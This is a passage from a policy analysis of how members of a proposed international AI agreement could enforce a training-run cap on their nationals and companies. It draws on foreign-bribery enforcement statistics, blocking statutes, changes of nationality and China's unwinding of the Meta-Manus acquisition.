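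### Which countries have punished anyone

By the end of 2024, members had sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). Sixteen of the 46 members had never reported a penalty of any kind. The table gives criminal cases by country to the end of 2021, from OECD (2022).

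| Member | Share of world exports | People sanctioned | Companies sanctioned | People acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.3% | 354 | 12 | 2 |
| United States | 9.0% | 122 | 155 | 4 |
| Hungary | 0.5% | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| Britain | 3.1% | 25 | 16 | 23 |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 25 | 9 | 5 |
| Brazil | 1.2% | 25 | Not applicable | 0 |
| France | 3.2% | 23 | 23 | 18 |
| Italy | 2.5% | 19 | 9 | 17 |
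| Switzerland | 2.1% | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Japan | 3.3% | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 other members with at least one sanction | | 41 | 26 | 50 |
| 19 members with none | | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Germany accounted for more than half of the people sanctioned, and the United States for 59 percent of the companies. Of the 44 members at the time, 19 had sanctioned no people or companies and another eight had sanctioned only one to three people and companies each, so 61 percent had done little or nothing. Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) found active enforcement in only two of 47 leading exporters.

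The German figure includes people who settled their cases, for example by paying a charity, and some of those cases concerned related offences. Finland had sanctioned no one, but it had prosecuted, and its courts had acquitted 18 people and four companies. Outside Germany, courts acquitted about three people for every seven sanctioned, so a member of an AI agreement could bring cases in good faith and lose many of them. The totals also include cases about bribes arranged from offices at home, and they don't show how many cases depended on nationality alone.

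Companies have become easier to penalise than people. Members sanctioned about 30 people a year until 2021 and 22 a year after that, while the number of companies sanctioned each year rose from about 11 to 17. Most of the large cases end in settlements. In the 31 coordinated cases, authorities reached 114 resolutions with at least 74 companies, all but one without a full trial. A company settles because it wants to keep its banks, customers and public contracts. M's parent company would have the same reasons to settle, but a barred developer with no business in any member state would not.

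### The American pause of 2025

Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention bars "considerations of national economic interest" from influencing bribery cases. On 10 February 2025 President Trump paused most enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days and ordered new guidelines that would put American competitiveness first. The Justice Department issued the guidelines in June and, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026), lifted the pause the next day.

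Enforcement fell sharply in 2025. The *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments* (2025) counts 15 American settlements with companies in 2024, with penalties of more than $1.7 billion. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) finds that the Justice Department brought seven actions in 2025, two of them against companies. That was the lowest level since the firm began counting in 2010. According to Jaeger in Compliance Week, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which handles civil cases, brought none, for the first time since 1999.

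Nobody has published an official count of the investigations that prosecutors dropped. Global Anti-Corruption Blog's *The Trump Administration’s Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) notes that a case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant ended, while others went ahead. One of those led to the February 2026 conviction of Charles Hunter Hobson, a coal executive who had bribed Egyptian officials.

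In May 2026 the department asked a court to drop charges against businessmen linked to India's Adani Group over an alleged $250 million in bribes. It said that the alleged conduct had not affected American companies or national security, and that India had investigated it. Under the old approach the case might well have gone to trial, but the department also said that cases like this one, against foreigners accused of acts abroad, are difficult to prosecute.

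The pause also affected other countries. In IBA Global Insight's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*, an Italian defence lawyer describes a marked fall in American extradition requests, and a French lawyer says he was told to stop assisting American prosecutors with an active French investigation. These are two lawyers' experiences, but they are consistent with the case counts.

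An AI agreement would face the same danger if one member had most of the laboratories and did most of the prosecuting. If that member's government lost interest, few people would face charges, even though the agreement and every member's laws would still be in force. Other members could prepare by building their own capacity to prosecute. Britain, France and Switzerland have formed a joint prosecutors' task force on bribery, which the Basel Institute on Governance's *Stepping up the fight against foreign bribery* praises for sharing intelligence and planning cases together. Enforcement may still be slow. Britain investigated the defence company Ultra Electronics for roughly eight years before reaching a settlement of about £15 million in May 2026.

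### How peer review works

Members of the OECD convention review one another's enforcement through the Working Group on Bribery. The convention has no court or fines for members that do not enforce it. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* explains that reviewers visit the country under review, talk to officials, companies and campaigners, and publish a report with recommendations. The group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one", so the country cannot veto its own report. If the country still does too little, the group can issue a critical press release or send a delegation to its ministers.

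The pressure has sometimes worked. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, citing national security, which Article 5 does not mention. The working group criticised Britain strongly in 2008, and parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. The act made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery, and Ultra Electronics accepted responsibility for such a failure in 2026. British reformers had wanted a new law for years, so the working group's criticism was not the only reason it passed.

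Other governments have followed only some of the advice. National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025) reports that Spain had carried out 15 of its 70 recommendations fully, 21 partly and 34 not at all. Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery* says that Belgium improved its laws after its 2013 review but convicted only five people and penalised no companies. The OECD Working Group on Bribery's *Public Summary Record* (2025) gives Belgium until March 2027 to report back, two years in which a developer could finish several generations of models.

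Peer review would also work poorly in an agreement with few members. If the United States and China were the only members at first, as MIRI expects, "consensus minus one" would let each country's main rival alone decide what its report said. They would need neutral reviewers from the start, perhaps employed by the body that inspects data centres.

### Listing weak states in public

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, applies stronger pressure. It sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its reviewers check whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work in practice, using evidence such as investigations, convictions and seized money. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" until they complete an agreed plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF can call on other countries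 to take measures against them.

Listing is costly because banks ask more questions about payments to and from a listed country, and some stop doing business there. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Some studies of earlier blacklists found little effect, so the cost is uncertain, but governments clearly want to get off the list. The FATF listed Pakistan in 2018. In February 2020, days before an FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. Pakistan left the list in 2022.

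Pakistan is not a member of the FATF, only of a regional partner body. An AI agreement could likewise list N as well as members that failed to enforce the agreement. N would not have to agree to anything, but chip makers, cloud companies and investors in member states would have to make extra checks before dealing with it. A member with weak enforcement could face slower approval of chip exports to it. Members might be more willing to use this penalty than the complete loss of chips in Belfield's proposal, because it is milder.

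The list would work only if the members supplied things that the listed country needed and couldn't easily get elsewhere. Powerful states would also tend to escape listing. In 2016 the FATF found serious gaps in American rules on company ownership but did not list the United States. A country usually stays on the grey list for a year or more, so an AI version would need faster reviews.

### What members would report

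An AI agreement could start with the OECD's reporting rules. These require members to report final outcomes such as convictions and acquittals, counting people and companies separately, but let them choose whether to report settlements and related offences. The OECD's *Turning enforcement data into better anti-corruption decisions* (2026) warns that differences in definitions and methods make national figures hard to use, as the German total shows. An AI agreement should define in advance what counts as a case and require members to report settlements.

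Members would also need to estimate how many of their citizens work for barred developers. A country with no prosecutions should have to explain why if 200 of its citizens do such work, but not if none do. Members should also report which investigations they closed and why, because a pause like the American one leads to closed investigations long before it affects convictions. They should also report licences granted, fines collected and the time taken to answer other members' requests for help.

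Some of this information would be sensitive. If M announced that it had found 14 citizens at a particular laboratory, N could guess how M knew and look for the source. M could instead give the details to the agreement's inspectors in confidence and publish only yearly totals that combine all barred developers.

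## Blocking laws, changes of nationality and company relocation

Even if every member enforces its law diligently, N can pass a blocking statute, which forbids people and companies in N to obey specified foreign laws written to apply to them. The researcher can also leave M's control altogether by giving up her citizenship, and the parent company can do so by moving its legal seat.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute

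In the early 1980s Western European companies were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from exporting equipment for the project. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to independent European manufacturers that used American technology under licence.

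European governments wanted the gas and the jobs. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies from obeying the American ban. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, to deliver its compressors. When the first three compressors left Le Havre in August, the US Commerce Department barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology, and the subsidiary lost access to technical data on a company computer in Pittsburgh.

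A court in The Hague heard a similar case that September. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had refused to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The judge ordered it to deliver, reasoning that the company was Dutch because it was formed in the Netherlands, and that the United States had no power over it on either nationality or effects grounds.

President Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them, and the pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984. The United States could impose large penalties, but it was imposing them on close allies that all wanted the pipeline. M would be in a similar position if N had powerful allies, though the parent company could still cut off the subsidiary's access to its models and code.

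### Europe's blocking statute

The European Union adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. An annex lists the foreign laws it blocks. Companies must tell the European Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects their interests. They must not comply with that law, and courts in the EU must not enforce foreign judgments based on it. Anyone who loses money because of a listed law can sue whoever caused the loss. The Commission may authorise a company to obey a listed law if disobeying would seriously damage the company or the EU.

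If N copied this regulation, its version would bind the subsidiary, which is a company of N, and the researcher while she worked there. It would do little to keep her in the job, because she could resign without giving a reason. It would not bind the parent company or the pension fund in M, though N could let the barred developer sue them and collect from any property they had in N.

The leading judgment on companies facing conflicting laws is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2021. Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. Telekom cancelled the contracts in November 2018, days after the United States restored sanctions on the bank. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

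The judges held that the ban on compliance applied even though no American official had given Telekom any instructions. A company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed law, it has to prove it had another reason. If it can't, a court may cancel the termination, unless this would harm the company out of proportion to the regulation's purpose. The court should consider the company's likely losses and whether it had asked the Commission for permission, which Telekom had not done.

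The judgment gives the weaker party a real remedy, but it also lets a company argue that it has too much business in America to obey European law. The penalties also give large companies little reason to obey. Each EU member sets its own, and Germany's maximum fine is €500,000. Telekom's group had American revenue of about €36 billion in 2018, so even a one-in-1,000 chance of losing that revenue for a year would be an expected loss of €36 million, or 72 times the fine. The expected loss of profit would be smaller, but the gap is large enough that few boards would need a more careful calculation to decide.

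### Which law European companies obeyed

European companies mostly obeyed the American sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there in 2018. Total said that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing, that Americans owned more than 30 percent of its shares, and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. EU imports from Iran, mostly oil, fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019.

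The threat behind these decisions was secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, usually by cutting them off from American banks or customers. They can apply to a foreign company that does nothing in the United States, so a dispute about jurisdiction matters less, and the company must choose between the American market and the sanctioned one.

Blocking laws have worked when both governments could agree on an exception. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about a hundred Cubans because an American investment firm was buying it. Austria started proceedings under the EU regulation, the American authorities gave the bank a licence, and the Cubans got their accounts back. The United States gave up almost nothing by granting the licence. M could not so easily license a training run above the cap, because the agreement forbids such runs.

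### China's blocking and anti-sanctions rules

China issued its first blocking rules in January 2021 and passed an Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law that June. According to Pinsent Masons' *When sanctions collide*, implementing rules in March 2025 gave more detail on how to enforce the law. The State Council issued broader regulations, Decree No. 835, in April 2026.

Reed Smith explains that under the decree, officials first decide whether a foreign measure is improper, considering whether it breaks international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether it harms China's interests. Once they announce that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out. Chinese citizens and companies can sue anyone who does. The government can also put foreign people or organisations that promote the measure on a Malicious Entity List, then refuse them visas, freeze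 their property and ban business with them.

If N adopted similar rules, M could argue that it has an appropriate connection to its own citizen, but this argument would be harder to make for the subsidiary. N could also list the officials who drafted M's law or researchers who campaigned for it. In CTILS's commentary *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), two Chinese lawyers expect the list to cover politicians, think tanks and scholars more than ordinary companies.

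According to the same commentary, the decree gives companies considerable leeway. A company may ask for permission to obey the foreign measure. It faces official penalties only if it breaches a prohibition order addressed to it, although a customer could sue it earlier. China evidently did not want to ruin its own companies by making them defy the United States.

On 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry used the 2021 rules for the first time, ordering that nobody recognise, enforce or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, notes that the order did not explain how officials would implement it.

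Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026) reports that China's financial regulator advised the largest banks to suspend new loans to the five refineries. According to The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* (2026), the regulator gave this advice orally before 1 May and did not tell banks to call in existing loans. Because the advice came before the blocking order, the banks were not defying the order. But the advice suggests that even Chinese regulators worried about the banks' access to dollars. The refineries had less to fear, because private refiners usually depend less on American finance than large state ones do, according to Fortune (2026).

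Courts have made it more expensive to obey American rules. Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) describes a case against Ocean Network Express, a Singapore-based shipping company that refused to complete a shipment of equipment from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker under American export controls. The contract was between companies from Hong Kong and Singapore and specified Singapore law, but the Shanghai Maritime Court applied the Chinese statute anyway and awarded damages. The defendants included a Shanghai company, which presumably made the judgment easier to collect.

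The AI conference NeurIPS faced the same pressure from both sides. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) recounts that NeurIPS briefly banned papers from Chinese companies under American sanctions in March 2026, citing legal advice. After Chinese organisations called for a boycott, NeurIPS withdrew the ban and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It could do so because the ban had apparently gone further than American law required. M's parent company could not back down in the same way if M's law clearly banned the training run.

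### When the researcher changes nationality

M's power over its researcher depends on her citizenship, and N could offer her citizenship of its own. AMEC's founder, whom the company first listed as American and later as Chinese, may have made a change of this kind. Chinese, Indian and Japanese law generally end a person's nationality when she voluntarily takes another, without her having to renounce it. If such a country joined the agreement, N could free that country's researchers from their home law by naturalising them.

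People can still be prosecuted for offences they committed before changing nationality, as the US State Department warns those who renounce their citizenship. If M's researcher joined the barred developer in March and became solely a citizen of N in September, M could charge her for six months of work. Prosecution would be easier if accepting the job were itself an offence, since she would have committed it on the first day. But M could not use nationality as grounds for charging her for anything she did from September onwards.

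M could also set conditions on renouncing its citizenship. Britain may refuse to register a renunciation during a war, South Korea restricts renunciation by men who have not done military service, and the United States taxes some wealthy people who renounce as if they had sold everything they own. M might refuse renunciation by anyone under investigation, or by anyone who had worked on frontier models in the past year. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, nobody shall be arbitrarily denied the right to change nationality, so a short delay with stated reasons would be much easier to defend than a permanent refusal.

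A member state could also make a citizen's duty continue after she changes nationality. From 1966 to 2008, the United States could tax some former citizens for ten years after they left, but mainly on income from the United States. A member state would have no such link to a former citizen's work in a non-member state. A promise not to join a barred developer, similar to the promises South Korean companies use, would work better, especially if the member state held back some of her pay or shares until the promise expired.

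Dual nationality is a smaller problem in law than in practice. A 1930 convention signed at The Hague allows each state to treat a dual national as its own citizen. M could therefore prosecute a researcher who was also a citizen of N, and N would have weak grounds to protest on her behalf. In practice, however, she could live in N indefinitely without a visa. An AI agreement should state that a second nationality is no defence.

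Residents who are not citizens need a separate rule. Britain's Bribery Act covers people who ordinarily live in Britain, and American outbound investment rules cover permanent residents. M could also cover its residents, but the rule would stop applying to them once they left for good. If someone from N worked in M's laboratories and then went home, only a promise not to join a barred developer would still bind them.

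### When the company moves its legal seat

A parent company in M can form a new company in N and have its shareholders swap their shares for shares in the new company. The group then has a parent in N, even if its managers and engineers have not moved. The old company must still obey M's law, but the new parent can take over the subsidiary in N, leaving M with no parent to hold responsible for that subsidiary.

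Under a 2004 US statute, a new foreign parent company still counts as American for tax purposes if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 percent of it and the group has no substantial business in the new country. For the business to count as substantial, regulations generally require about a quarter of the group's staff, assets and income to be there. M could use a similar rule, so that moving only on paper would not change a company's status.

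The rule would not bind a company that actually moved its staff and machines. M could require permission before a laboratory transferred chips, model weights or unpublished code abroad, and could demand a deposit that the company would lose if it later exceeded the cap. M could also consider where the work began, not just where the company is registered, as China did with Manus.

### The Manus case

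Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its Chinese founders built the company in Beijing and Wuhan, but its parent, Butterfly Effect, was incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The product attracted worldwide attention in March 2025, and the American venture firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million investment.

The US Treasury asked Benchmark whether its new outbound investment rules covered the deal. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) sets out two arguments that Benchmark's lawyers had given the firm for why they did not. The first was that Manus did not train the models it used, which came from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, although it fine-tuned some of them. The second was that Manus was not technically Chinese, because its parent was in the Cayman Islands, its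 staff worked in four countries and its data was on servers outside China. Treasury had not penalised Benchmark by July 2026, when it fined Amidi. Its October 2026 draft would weaken the second argument.

Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. Gordon suggests it may have moved to escape American investment rules and buy advanced chips more easily. In late December Meta finished buying the company for about $2 billion and announced that Manus would close its operations in China.

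China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026. In March, officials summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. Their former staff kept working at Meta's office in Singapore. On 27 April, China ordered the parties to undo the sale, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

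The one-sentence order gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) infers that the government relied on its 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment, and finds that the government had never before used them to undo a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" without naming a company, which O'Melveny reads as a sign that officials were looking past the legal structure to the Chinese business behind it.

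Meta had said the deal was lawful, but it complied with China's order. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus. Manus told users in August that it would delete some data created since 29 December, according to the Reuters story *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). On 1 September Manus became independent again under its founders. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion.

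Manus had a different home depending on which test a government applied.

| Test | Home of Manus after the move, before Meta bought it | How a company could avoid the test |
|---|---|---|
| Where the parent company was formed | Cayman Islands | Form a new parent |
| Headquarters | Singapore | Move the senior managers |
| Majority ownership | Unclear from public reports | Sell shares |
| Founders' nationality | China | Take another citizenship |
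| Where the technology was developed | China | Start abroad |

The last test is the hardest for an existing company to escape, but it can give several states a claim. Manus ran partly on Anthropic's models, so the United States could have called some of Manus's technology American. Overlapping claims would do little harm among members of an AI agreement if they agreed not to punish a company twice, since they would all enforce the same cap. M could therefore claim any laboratory that met at least one of the tests. A time limit would be sensible, because a laboratory that has replaced all its code and most of its staff has little remaining connection to M.

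M should be careful about taking the result as proof that such tests work, because China had the two founders on its territory and several of the investors were Chinese. Meta also risked losing revenue from advertisers in China, which came to about $18 billion in 2024 even though China blocks its main services. Singapore did not resist. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) quotes no protest from the government, and a minister there said that the home country decides whether a technology company may leave. N would be unlikely to say the same, because it wants the barred developer.

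China also undid a sale, which is easier than stopping research. Meta could return the shares and cut off the data, but Manus engineers had worked in its AI team for months, and Meta's staff would still know what they had learned from them.

A strict rule on leaving may also persuade founders to start elsewhere. Duncan Clark, a consultant who advised Alibaba in its early days, expects founders to conclude that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. M should apply exit rules from the day it announces them, because a year's notice would give its most mobile laboratories a year to leave.

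### China's draft controls on AI technology

China used rules about who owns a business against Manus, and on 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed rules for AI technology itself. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. An exporter would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

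Companies already have to register these exports in advance while the ministry prepares the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* lists 40 new items on the registration list, which also covers biotechnology and solar power. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

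Under controls like these, a company such as Manus might need a licence to take its code to Singapore, whatever its parent company's nationality. M could use the same approach to stop a laboratory from moving its technology abroad while M still had the power to search the laboratory's offices. But the exemption for remote access would let a barred developer in N use M's models for its research.

China already applies some export controls to foreigners who handle Chinese-made goods. Tao and Qi (2026) report in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* that in June 2026 it forbade people in any country to transfer Chinese-made dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. The United States has long applied similar controls to American goods. If both countries joined an AI agreement, a laboratory in N would have trouble finding equipment that neither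 of them could claim to control.

### How the size of the membership changes these limits

If the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan formed a club without the United States or China, most of the leading laboratories would be outside it. A researcher who wanted to leave could move to California and eventually become an American, and her employer could follow without losing its largest market. A European company that obeyed the club's rules might also face American retaliation. It would then have the same reason to obey American law instead that Total and Telekom had.

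A US law signed in September 2026 allows tariffs of up to 100 percent on countries that import Russian oil or gas, according to Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026). Congress could pass a similar law against countries that punished people for working at American AI companies.

A club of this kind would have some leverage if it included the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips; Taiwan, which makes most of those chips; and South Korea, which makes much of the memory they need. But the machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. Using these supplies to stop American laboratories would therefore be a serious risk.

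If only one of the two large countries joined, the other would be the obvious place to go for anyone who wanted to leave. It could offer money, chips, customers and a passport, and it already has laws for resisting the first country's demands. Manus and the five refineries were both caught in disputes of this kind between the two countries.

N would have much less to offer if the United States and China both joined the treaty. The two countries produce more than 40 percent of the world's output and have most of the leading laboratories. A company that obeyed N's blocking law could lose its customers in both countries, its access to dollars and much of its hardware. China's commerce ministry said that its May 2026 order did not affect the country's international obligations, so China's blocking rules would probably not interfere with a treaty it had joined. A company could still move to India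 or the Gulf, but few large companies would give up both markets to finish one training run.

The size of members' markets would give them less leverage over individuals than over companies. A researcher does not need to sell anything in America or China, and a single willing state can give her a passport, a salary and a home. She could safely travel to fewer places, though, because any member might arrest her.

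An agreement that depended on both countries would also be fragile. If either withdrew, it would immediately become the best place for the other's researchers and companies to go. The agreement could require a year's notice before a withdrawal took effect and keep the rules on nationals, companies and investment in force during that year. The remaining members would then have time to call their people home and tighten their exit rules before the departing country began accepting their researchers and companies.
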